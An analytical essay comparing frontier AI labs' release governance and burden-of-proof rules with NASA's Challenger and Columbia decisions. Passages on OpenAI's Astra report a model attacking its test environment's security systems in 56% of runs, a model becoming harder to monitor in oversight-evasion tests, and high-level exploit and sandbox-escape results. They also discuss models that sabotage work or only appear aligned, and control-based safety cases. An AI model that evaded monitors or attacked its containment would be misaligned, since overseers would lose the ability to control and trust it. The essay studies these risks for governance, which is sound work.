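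Sending the comments with the report is a safeguard because an objection that Anthropic's staff make during the review should then reach the company's directors in writing, which the engineers' worries about Challenger's O-rings never did at NASA. However, the policy does not require anyone to answer or publish the objection.

Anthropic has also narrowed the group of employees who can read the complete report. Until July 2026, it had to share it with all staff who held its regular clearance. Version 3.4 requires it to share the complete report with at least 200 employees and give the others a version with as little removed as possible. Anthropic said it made the change because the company was growing and some information was too sensitive to share so widely. Two hundred people is still a large audience for a secret document, but an employee outside the group may be unable to criticise the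 most important part.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, based on the company's risk assessments, and checks major contracts against the policy. The officer must also make sure the policy has enough resources, handle reports of violations, and interpret unclear wording. The officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

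The threshold for models that automate AI research shows how much the officer may have to interpret. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, probably because AI systems are doing much of the work. Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use 3 times as much computing and their methods become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of $3 \times 3 = 9$ times. Two such years give $9 \times 9 = 81$, so a year of doubled progress would need a gain of about 81 times, not 18.

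The calculation is simple, but someone has to decide what normal progress would have been and how much of the increase is due to AI. In July 2026, Anthropic added a requirement that progress speed up overall. A model does not cross the threshold if it only keeps research at its usual pace when research would otherwise have slowed down. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and steady progress might just stay steady. This choice is defensible, but the people who propose such definitions also decide whether a model meets them.

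The Columbia board objected to a similar arrangement in the shuttle programme, where managers had a launch schedule to meet. Anthropic's officer may not have a competing goal like that, but the policy describes the officer only as a designated member of staff and has no rule against choosing someone who also has research or commercial goals.

It is also unclear whether the officer can stop a release. The officer has to approve relevant decisions, but the policy gives the final decision to the chief executive and the officer jointly and has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. An officer who refused to approve a release would have a good argument that the policy gives them a veto, but that argument might not succeed against the chief executive.

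### What governs a single release at Anthropic

Anthropic can release several models between risk reports, so a new model often comes out without a new report. The closest equivalent at NASA would be to hold flight readiness reviews a few times a year and launch between them.

Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The analysis must explain how the new model changes the earlier conclusions about chemical and biological weapons, automated research, or models acting against the company's wishes. It may appear in a system card, the document companies publish with a new model to describe its abilities and test results.

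Anthropic's policy doesn't require a separate analysis for smaller improvements. The officer must still approve relevant releases based on the company's risk assessments, and Anthropic has promised either to keep following the safety practices described in its last report or to record and report any noteworthy change. This makes sense when the new model is much like the old one, but it depends on someone correctly judging that the model is not "significantly" more capable, and the policy sets no numerical threshold for that.

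Some fixed protections also apply to every release. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic has promised to maintain or improve safeguards it calls ASL-3. These include filters that detect dangerous requests and answers, rewards for people who find ways round the filters, and security controls to protect the model. The company can replace individual safeguards as long as the overall protection is at least as strong.

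The rules for internal deployment allow more delay. Once Anthropic determines that a model its staff are already using poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, but the policy sets no deadline for making that determination. The next risk report must also explain how the company decided on the internal deployments made since the previous report and consider whether those decisions still seem reasonable.

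### Why Anthropic gave up fixed safeguards

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, tied the company's decisions more closely to a list of AI Safety Levels, each with specific controls. The company committed not to train or release a model until adequate safeguards were in place, whatever other companies were doing.

The rules became less specific well before Anthropic abandoned them. In October 2024, Anthropic reported several small failures to follow its own policy in the first year (Anthropic, 2026). For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic considered the safety risk minimal and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. The second version of the policy replaced tests chosen in advance with a general duty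 to show that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also shifted emphasis from how safeguards had to work to what they had to achieve.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and relied more on subjective judgement than it would have liked. To avoid relying on that judgement alone, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced most of the fixed requirements for future models with periodic risk reports.

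One of the two main reasons Anthropic gives for the change is competition. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others carried on with weak safeguards, the careful company could lose its influence and its ability to do safety research, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company does not promise to do the latter alone.

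The other reason is that nobody knows enough to write a good list. Anthropic found specific controls for future models too rigid, because researchers may discover better safeguards or learn that the old ones addressed the wrong danger. It would rather require a strong argument that the risk is low and let each company decide how to keep it low. The unreported cold reading on Challenger's booster gives this approach some support, since a risk report gives staff a place to raise a danger that no list includes.

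The main objection to risk reports is that they leave more room for argument than a list of required controls. An employee can check whether a required control exists, and if it doesn't, the release has to wait. With a risk report, someone has to judge whether the argument is convincing, and at Anthropic that normally falls to two people inside the company, one of whom is responsible for its commercial success. If they are inclined to accept too much risk because outsiders would bear most of the harm, a flexible standard makes that easier. Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should eventually judge the assessments.

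The old list was also weaker than it looked, because Anthropic could rewrite it. In May 2025, for example, the company removed some kinds of insider from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand, arguing that the dangers in question did not depend much on a few employees stealing a model. But weakening a fixed rule requires changing its text, and anyone can compare the two versions. If executives instead accept a weaker argument than they would have accepted a year earlier, the policy can stay the same, and outsiders would have to read two long, partly redacted reports closely to notice.

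OpenAI's framework is closer to the new approach than the old one. It describes its safeguards as illustrations, not a definitive checklist, and the test is whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Both companies thus rely on the judgement of a few people when they decide, so who those people are matters more than it would under a fixed list.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Four other large developers had published frameworks by the end of 2025. They revise these documents often, so later versions may differ from the ones described here.

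Google DeepMind gave the decision to committees. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reached one of the company's capability thresholds could go to general release only after an internal governance body found its safety case adequate. On paper, this body has more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group because it can refuse a release rather than only advise on it. In September 2025, the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

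Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* was closer to OpenAI's procedure. Staff sent a recommendation to the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates, who made the final decision. In it, staff had to argue that the benefits of releasing the model outweighed the remaining risk. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* left the decision to a leadership team, which could approve the release, ask for more tests or require better safeguards. xAI's framework made people responsible for particular risks, but that doesn't by itself establish who can approve or stop a release.

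### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules differ most on what happens to objections and on when internal deployment needs a review.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Staff prepare the capabilities and safeguards reports. The framework does not identify who proposes the release. | Specialists draft the risk report. The policy does not identify who proposes a single release. |
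| Who reviews | The Safety Advisory Group | Other employees and, usually, trusted outsiders |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Can anyone inside veto a release? | The Safety Advisory Group cannot. The board can reverse a decision. | The officer must approve relevant decisions, but the policy has no rule for a disagreement with the chief executive. |
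| Do the rules cover internal deployment? | Yes. Since 2026 a model needs a safety review before staff use it in ordinary work, but it is unclear who gives final approval. | Yes, for models with significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The public analysis can come after staff start using the model. |
| Must the company record disagreement? | It must record the Safety Advisory Group's decision and reasoning. There is no stated rule on minority views. | It must send internal comments on the risk report to the board and the trust. There is no stated duty to answer them. |

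## Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines which side must make its case, those who think a launch is safe or those who think it isn't. It matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because the side with the burden then loses. An unanswered question therefore delays the launch if managers have to show that it is safe, but not if engineers have to show that it is dangerous.

NASA normally required the people who wanted to launch to prove that it was safe, but on the night before Challenger's launch the burden of proof shifted to the engineers who wanted to wait. The Thiokol vice president who changed his recommendation that night testified that he hadn't noticed the shift until days later.

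### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the evening from participants' testimony. Early in the afternoon, a manager at Marshall asked Thiokol whether it was worried about the forecast cold. Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol's plant in Utah, gathered the engineers, who were alarmed because the forecast was far below any temperature they had data for. Ebeling telephoned Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at Kennedy, who learned that the forecast was 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time of 9:38 am. McDonald wanted the engineers, not the programme managers, to make the decision, and he asked them to recommend a minimum launch temperature.

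In a first call at 5:45 pm, Thiokol suggested waiting until at least noon. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, took this as a recommendation to delay and advised his boss, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich, the programme manager at Level II. Reinartz thought Thiokol was only raising questions. He later confirmed to the commission that he had decided not to take the matter to Level II.

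The main call began at 8:45 pm, with 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Thiokol's engineers explained that each joint had a primary O-ring and a backup. When a booster ignites, the pressure inside it starts to bend the joint's metal parts away from each other, and the primary O-ring has to move across its groove and seal the gap before they bend too far. Boisjoly was comfortable if this happened within the first 0.17 seconds. He feared that it would take longer in the cold, because cold hardens the rubber and hard rubber seals poorly. By the time hot gas got past the primary O-ring, the backup might no longer be able to seal either.

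Boisjoly's best evidence came from the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, when the joints were at about 53°F (12°C). After that flight he had found jet-black grease behind the primary O-rings, a sign that gas had got past them. The others on the call asked him to put a number on the danger, and he couldn't. Somebody pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had been much worse, but he had no more data to support this. He and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, had been trying since October to get more measurements of how rubber springs back when cold.

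Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F, the limit of their flight experience. Mulloy asked Kilminster, the head of Thiokol's booster programme, for his view, and Kilminster supported the engineers. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy argued that the backup seal would still work, and he objected to the new limit. He told the commission that the existing criteria set a minimum of 31°F for the air but none for the joints. His objection was also that a 53°F minimum might keep NASA from launching until April. McDonald testified that Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy thought the mornings would be warm enough again by Thursday, two days after the planned launch.

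At about 10:30 pm, Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line so that Thiokol's staff could talk privately, but they took half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each gave up when he thought nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers, including Mason, Lund and Kilminster, settled the recommendation among themselves. Their technical argument was that O-rings had still sealed in tests after engineers cut large pieces out of them, which suggested that the seals could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen. But Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching.

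McDonald wasn't part of this discussion and spent the half hour arguing with the NASA managers at Kennedy. He believed Thiokol had qualified the boosters only down to 40°F. Mulloy replied that this limit referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was about 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, since the huge mass of propellant would barely cool even if the seals sat in extreme cold for hours. He suggested launching in the late afternoon, when he expected 48 to 50°F, but the managers said they had rejected this because of conditions at an overseas emergency landing site.

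When Kilminster came back on the line at about 11 pm, he called the temperature data inconclusive and recommended launching. NASA wanted this in writing. McDonald, the company's representative at the launch site, thought he would have to sign, and he refused. Kilminster signed instead and faxed the page. McDonald told the NASA managers that he wouldn't want to explain to a board of inquiry why they had launched outside the range the boosters were qualified for. He would have cancelled the launch because of the cold seals, the ice on the launch pad and the storm at sea.

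Mulloy and Reinartz promised to pass on McDonald's concerns, and he assumed that this included the seals. The late-night call to Aldrich covered the storm and, briefly, the ice, but not the seals. At 5 am Mulloy and Reinartz told the director of Marshall, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that it had been resolved. Lucas was not in the launch approval chain and did not pass this on. Neither Aldrich nor Moore, who headed Level I, learned that Thiokol had at first advised against launching.

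### How the question changed

At earlier reviews, McDonald had to justify flying with even minor defects, such as a loss of vacuum while a nozzle part was curing. He found this unpleasant but right. He testified that on 27 January, Thiokol instead had to prove that its hardware was not ready. Lund remembered trying and failing to prove that the motor wouldn't work.

Nobody could have proved that all the seals would fail in the cold, because most of them worked. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five held during the launch. Boisjoly claimed only that the cold might slow the seals enough to matter, at a temperature where nobody had tried them.

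Something similar happened the next morning over ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the part of the shuttle that carried the crew, told NASA it could not assure that it was safe to fly, because it couldn't predict where the ice would go when the engines lit. If Rockwell had to show that it was safe to fly, this was a reason to wait. But NASA's director of shuttle engineering did not take it as a "no". The commission considered Rockwell's position ambiguous and found that the ice did not cause the accident. It also wrote that NASA seemed to be asking a contractor to prove that the launch was not safe.

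Some of the managers disputed the engineers' account of the teleconference. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, Hardy thought the questioning was much like that in earlier reviews, and Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer. They could have done so even if everyone had agreed about who had to prove what. But the shifted burden of proof made it easier, because they could please the customer just by truthfully admitting that their evidence was inconclusive.

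### What the flight data showed

During the call, people compared the flight at 53°F with the one at 75°F. Gas had got past the seals on both, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. The commission later published a plot of the flights with O-ring damage and another of all flights, and they give very different impressions.

Seven earlier flights had damage in these joints, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. These seven temperatures show no clear pattern by themselves, but the 16 flights without damage were all at 66°F or above.

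| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66 to 81°F | 19 | 3 |

The table leaves out one flight whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. If damage had nothing to do with temperature, the chance that the four coldest of 23 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

$$\frac{7}{23}\times\frac{6}{22}\times\frac{5}{21}\times\frac{4}{20}\approx 0.004,$$

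or about 1 in 250. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because it uses a dividing line chosen after looking at the results. The temperatures are also estimates, which engineers calculated from a thermal model. Even so, the pattern is hard to dismiss, and most of it comes from flights on which nothing went wrong. It is easy to see why people investigating damage would leave those flights out.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used the data from before the accident to estimate the danger. They first fitted a curve for the chance $p$ that a particular primary O-ring would be damaged at temperature $t$, in degrees Fahrenheit:

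$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=5.085-0.1156\,t.$$

"Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle: Pre-Challenger Prediction of Failure" puts the chance of damage to a given primary O-ring at about 14% at 60°F and 82% at 31°F. Such damage doesn't by itself destroy a shuttle, so the paper also estimates the chance that gas would get past the ring and that the backup would then fail. It puts the overall chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F.

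These estimates are very uncertain. The curve extends well beyond the data, since 31°F is 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, and there were few cases from which to estimate how often a backup seal would fail. But a 13% risk would be far too high for most purposes, and even a risk several times smaller would have been a good reason to wait.

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, partly blamed the engineers. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he argued that their charts never showed damage against temperature for all the flights, and that one good graph would have made the danger obvious. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002) that the engineers did not have the temperatures for all the flights that night. They also objected that Tufte's graph mixed air temperatures with joint temperatures. They said he had misunderstood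 the engineers' argument, which was about gas getting past the seals in the cold, not damage in general.

Tufte was right that the undamaged flights would have strengthened the engineers' case, but the engineers only needed such a strong case because the burden of proof had shifted to them. Under NASA's usual rule, they should only have had to show that no shuttle had launched below 53°F and that there was a physical reason to expect trouble. The people who wanted to launch would then have had to find the missing temperatures and draw the graph.

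### When a risk is worth taking

Demanding proof of danger is a bad rule, but demanding proof of safety would ground every spacecraft. A better approach is to compare the risk with what is at stake, as in the earlier formula for holding back a model. If a launch brings a benefit $B$ when all goes well and a harm $H$ when it fails, and the chance of failure is $p$, it is worth $(1-p)B-pH$ on average. It is better than not launching only if

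$$p<\frac{B}{B+H}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that losing a shuttle does 19 times as much harm as a successful flight does good, so $B=1$ and $H=19$. The break-even chance of failure is then $1/20$, or 5%. If the chance of failure is 13%, NASA should not launch. But someone who demands proof of danger will launch, because the shuttle has an 87% chance of surviving and nobody can prove that it won't. At 60°F, the estimated risk was about 2%, so NASA should launch under this rule even though nobody has proved that it is safe.

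The rule compares launching with never launching, but waiting is usually also an option. Suppose the chance of failure is 4% today and will be 2% tomorrow, and that a day's delay reduces the launch's value by 0.1. Launching today is worth $0.96-0.04\times19=0.20$. Launching tomorrow is worth $0.98-0.02\times19-0.1=0.50$. Today's launch passes the 5% test, but NASA should still wait. Waiting is better than launching now if the value lost by the delay is less than the fall in risk multiplied by $B+H$. With the estimates for 31°F and 60°F, that product is $0.11\times20=2.2$, more than twice the whole benefit of the flight. So it mattered a lot whether Challenger would have to wait until Thursday or until April.

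Neither Boisjoly nor the managers on the call could put a number on $p$, but a decision doesn't always need an exact number. If the break-even point is 5% and the evidence is compatible with anything from 1% to 20%, the person who wants to launch needs more evidence that $p$ is below 5%. People can also reasonably disagree about $H$, especially when it includes other people's lives. Writing down the values at least lets them argue about it before the launch.

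### Dangers that cannot be ruled out

A company can adopt a rule that it takes precautions whenever it can't rule out a danger, even if nobody has proved the danger exists. When critics have to prove danger, the company can keep going by not running the tests that might help them. The rule removes that incentive because missing tests count against the company. Before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's lack of measurements of cold rubber weakened the argument for delay, though it should have counted against launching.

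Taken literally, the rule would apply to everything, because nobody can rule anything out completely. It needs some evidence to trigger it, such as a sharp rise in test scores. It also works best when it requires something less drastic than a ban. Stricter security and a few weeks of testing can be worthwhile at a much lower level of risk than would justify abandoning a model.

OpenAI followed this approach with Astra in August 2026, when it tightened security and paused some work before it knew whether the model had reached the Critical level. It also began more extensive tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

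A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a broad goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. Astra did much better on these than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and operating system. Astra built a file that escaped the browser's protections when opened and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in the operating system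 to give an ordinary account full control.

This evidence convinced OpenAI that Astra had reached the Critical level. If the company had waited for the evidence before tightening security, its staff would have worked with a Critical model under the weaker rules for weeks.

Before the release, OpenAI separately had to be satisfied that its safeguards were good enough. In one set of tests, where people used tricks to get round the model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company needed its filters and account monitoring to stop the requests Astra did not refuse.

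Another test was modelled on the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI gave the models very difficult hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. How reassuring Astra's result is depends partly on the number of tests. A model that misbehaves 1% of the time has a $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, chance of showing no misbehaviour in 300 independent tests. So 300 clean tests would be good evidence that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is below one in a million. They would also be weak evidence about situations unlike the test, or about a model that could tell it was being tested.

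OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations, with wider access to follow within days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. This weakened the case for release because monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI was relying on. OpenAI had placed the burden of proof on itself when it decided how dangerous Astra might be, and it also judged whether it had met that burden when it decided that the safeguards were adequate.

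### Safety cases

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must make the argument in writing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) ties that argument to a given operational context, so a good argument for giving Astra's hacking abilities to a few vetted testers would not justify giving them to everyone.

The argument usually starts from particular ways in which things could go badly wrong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies methods from other safety-critical industries to AI, works through two of them: a model with abilities useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that only appears to share its developers' goals. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four kinds of argument a developer might use:

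- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Control measures would stop it from causing one.
- It could cause a catastrophe but can be trusted not to.
- Credible AI advisers judge it safe, an argument meant for much more powerful systems than those of 2024.

The first argument is the simplest because it doesn't depend on the model's goals or on how well the safeguards work. Once OpenAI had placed Astra at the Critical level, it could no longer use this argument about cyberattacks. It had to rely instead on control measures and on Astra's good behaviour in tests, both of which are harder to establish.

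OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 apply the idea to training runs. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), the safety documentation should cover how the company trains the model to behave well, contains it, and monitors what it does. If staff don't respond to a priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

Once the safety case is finished, another employee has to look for flaws in the argument, estimate the risk independently, and write up both in a dissent report. The team responsible for the training must reply. The documents then go to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom can veto the run.

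Had these rules applied to the Thiokol meeting, Boisjoly and Thompson would have put their objection in writing, the managers would have had to answer it, and Lund could have stopped the launch by himself. He might still have given in, since he had as much reason as anyone to keep the customer happy. The quality of a dissent report also depends on the person who writes it, and an employee who has to find objections to every training run may start to treat the task as a formality.

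OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. Under them, a single senior leader can stop a training run because the safety case is weak. That veto does not cover public release, and the *Preparedness Framework* gives no one below the board the power to block a release.

### How Waymo approves new driving software

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, must decide whether each new version of its software is ready for the road. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria the company uses to decide. Waymo (2025) presented this as the first time a driverless-car company had published so much detail about its safety process.

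Some of the criteria measure how well the software drives. For example, Waymo predicts how many collisions of each severity it will have per million miles and compares this with the rate for human drivers. It also simulates dangerous situations caused by other road users and compares the software with a benchmark, such as a model of an attentive, sober driver. Other criteria cover whether staff have finished tasks such as dealing with every serious bug, or are ready to suspend the service if a new danger appears.

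Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation. The specialist responsible for each method proposes a target, a committee of senior leaders reviews it, and a Safety Board approves it. After the evaluation, the specialists report how the software did, the committee drafts a recommendation, and the board decides. Setting targets first avoids disputes like Mulloy's with Thiokol over a limit proposed the night before a launch. It also avoids the problem OpenAI had with Astra, when the company was still working out what a Critical model required while deciding whether to release one.

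The board can approve the software with conditions. It can limit the total mileage, allow more of it in cities where Waymo has more experience, or update a few cars at a time. A limit on mileage can make an uncertain risk acceptable. To use invented numbers, suppose Waymo expects one serious crash per 10 million miles, but the true rate might be as much as five times as high. If the board allows only 1 million miles at first, it should expect at most half a serious crash before staff can compare the predictions with what happened.

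Another team, led by certified safety experts, writes a safety case for the approval process itself. These experts did not develop or run the methods they examine, and Favarò and colleagues hope this will make them less likely to look only for confirmation. A further reviewer then checks the work for bias.

The process leaves plenty of room for judgement. The board considers all twelve criteria together, so missing one target doesn't automatically stop a release, although Favarò and colleagues note that a single event has blocked a deployment. They don't publish the targets, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the targets are. The people who want to release the software bear the burden of proof, but everyone who reviews their case or decides on it also works for Waymo.

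### Can anyone prove that a general model is safe?

People use a frontier model for millions of different tasks, and no set of tests can cover them all. Critics of a strict burden of proof can therefore argue that it is impossible to meet, and that a company that tried to meet it would never release anything. Because the models are so useful, never releasing them would also do harm.

This is a good objection to demanding certainty, but the burden of proof only determines who has to make the case, not how strong the case must be. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), the international and European rules for automated driving define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. Nobody has to prove that a driverless car will never hit anyone. A company that wants to release an AI model could likewise be required to show that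 the chance of a catastrophe is below a stated level, for a stated group of users and with stated safeguards. If it can't show this for the general public, it may be able to for a hundred vetted customers.

This standard is much harder to apply to AI than to cars, however. Human drivers crash often enough for Waymo to calculate their crash rate and compare it with that of its software. There is no similar rate for a model that helps someone attack a power grid, and people's estimates of the risk may differ by a factor of a hundred. If the break-even point is somewhere in that range, a safety case will not settle their disagreement, but it can still show which assumption they disagree about and what test might change their minds.

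Limits on use also protect less with AI models than with cars. A car can only do so much damage, so limiting mileage limits the total harm fairly reliably. With an AI model, one user out of a hundred might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so who the users are matters more than how many there are. A company that releases a model in stages therefore needs a separate argument that the early users are trustworthy and that nobody else can get access. Unauthorized users reportedly got access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview on the first day.

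## How known problems come to be accepted

Even when the people who want to launch have to prove that launching is safe, they can come to rely on the wrong kind of proof. If a part doesn't meet a requirement but the flight ends well, they may conclude that the requirement was too strict. After several such flights the fault is familiar, and nobody remembers deciding to ignore the rule. This happened twice in the shuttle programme, first with the O-rings in the boosters and then with the foam on the fuel tank.

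### O-ring erosion

Thiokol expected the booster joints to close more tightly under pressure, and nobody expected hot gas to reach the O-rings. In a 1977 test with pressurised water, the joint opened instead, by up to 0.052 inches. Thiokol's engineers didn't think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall centre, recommended a redesign and called leaving the joint unchanged "unacceptable". He then wrote two protest memos, which his branch chief signed and sent to superiors in 1978 and 1979. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no reply to either.

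In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall's managers accepted that the second O-ring might not work as a backup once the joint had opened. Under the shuttle's requirements, a system like this had to survive one failure, so NASA needed a waiver. L. Michael Weeks, an official at headquarters, signed it on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Aldrich and a colleague told the commission that NASA approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead, which Weeks denied. Glynn Lunney, who ran the shuttle programme at the time, testified that he still expected the second ring to work unless the parts fitted together unusually badly. So NASA had formally stopped counting on the second ring as a backup, although the managers who agreed to this thought it would usually work.

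Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in November 1981, when it eroded the rubber to a depth of 0.053 inches. Managers did not discuss this at the next flight readiness review. In February 1984, two more rings eroded on a single flight. Thiokol calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches, and in the laboratory a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. NASA approved the next flight on that basis, accepting erosion up to a limit even though the rings were not supposed to erode at all.

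Mulloy told the commission that the safety margin was a factor of about two and a half. He was comparing the 0.125 inches that a ring could lose in a later test with the 0.053 inches lost on the worst flight. But the commission's staff pointed out that managers had approved earlier flights by comparing 0.095 inches with 0.090, a margin of about 5%.

NASA also made the erosion more common. Before launch, staff pumped air into the joint to check that the rings sealed. From early 1984 they used a higher pressure so that the test would reliably find leaks, but the air blew holes in the putty that protected the rings from the heat. Only one of the first nine flights had a damaged ring in the joints between the booster segments. After the change, more than half did. Mulloy agreed that the test could cause the damage, but he and Thiokol kept it because they wanted to be sure the rings sealed.

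Then a flight in April 1985 showed that the calculated limit was wrong. The first ring in the joint next to a booster's nozzle never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum. The second ring was damaged too, though it held. This failure led Mulloy to impose the launch constraint in July. Engineers concluded that a low-pressure leak test had missed a faulty ring, and they raised the pressure for the nozzle joints as well. They may have been right about that ring, but Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that the calculation's failure for the nozzle joint should also have made them distrust it for the joints between the segments. When managers presented the failure at headquarters, they did not mention how far the damage exceeded the prediction.

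Mulloy thought the constraint required him to present the latest erosion at each review and show that it was within past experience. Under that interpretation, he could waive it before every launch without anyone fixing the joint.

In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although engineers were still looking for a solution. When the commission asked Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer who had recommended this, why he would close it then, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff at Marshall marked the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy testified that this was a mistake and that he had turned the request down. But because the problem was marked as closed, nobody raised the constraint at the flight readiness review.

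### Foam loss

NASA's original requirements were just as strict about debris. The fuel tank was not supposed to shed debris that could endanger the shuttle, and the shuttle's heat protection only had to withstand impacts of 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip dropped from a table. Debris did so much damage on the first flight, in 1981, that NASA replaced more than 300 tiles. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, engineers said afterwards that they would have had trouble clearing Columbia to fly if they had known this would happen. But the shuttle had come back, and foam kept coming off on later flights. Photographs show foam loss on 65 of the 79 flights with clear enough images to tell.

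Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam shaped by hand where struts joined the shuttle to the tank. The first piece known to have come off there, in 1983, measured 19 by 12 inches. NASA recorded it as an in-flight anomaly, which meant that it had to solve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the anomaly once workers had repaired the tiles, and the paperwork had no record of anyone fixing the foam.

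In 1992 a piece of foam measuring 26 by 10 inches came off the same ramp and caused the largest area of tile damage up to then. One NASA office called this an "accepted risk", while the office responsible for the tank decided it was not a safety issue. The two labels mean very different things, because managers who accept a risk admit that there is one. The board found that people had come to use them almost interchangeably, so it was hard to tell whether NASA thought foam was dangerous.

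Engineers trying to fix the foam also came to treat the usual level of damage as normal. After a 1997 flight came back with 308 marks, they thinned and vented part of the foam over the next nine missions. They closed the problem when foam losses fell to an "acceptable level", which the board found was the level of earlier flights.

NASA had a much clearer warning in December 1988, when debris from a booster knocked a tile off Atlantis. The tile happened to cover a thick metal plate over an antenna. The mission's commander, Robert Gibson, told the board that without that plate, hot gas might have burned through.

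### The last review before Columbia

On 7 October 2002, during mission STS-112, the left ramp shed another piece, about 4 by 5 by 12 inches. It hit a ring near the base of a booster and tore a hole 4 inches wide and 3 inches deep in the insulation. The group that analysed launch photographs recommended recording the loss as an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier loss from the ramp that it knew about. The programme's managers decided against it. They asked the tank office to find the cause and report by 5 December, although the next launch, STS-113, was due on 10 November. They later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight.

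The tank office argued for flying at the STS-113 flight readiness review on 31 October. It said that foam had never caused dangerous damage, that the ramp's design and manufacture had not changed, that experienced people had applied the foam, and that foam was no more or less likely to come off than before. The design had changed, and the board thought the other points were weak even where they were true. If nobody has fixed a fault, an unchanged probability means only that it is as likely to happen as last time.

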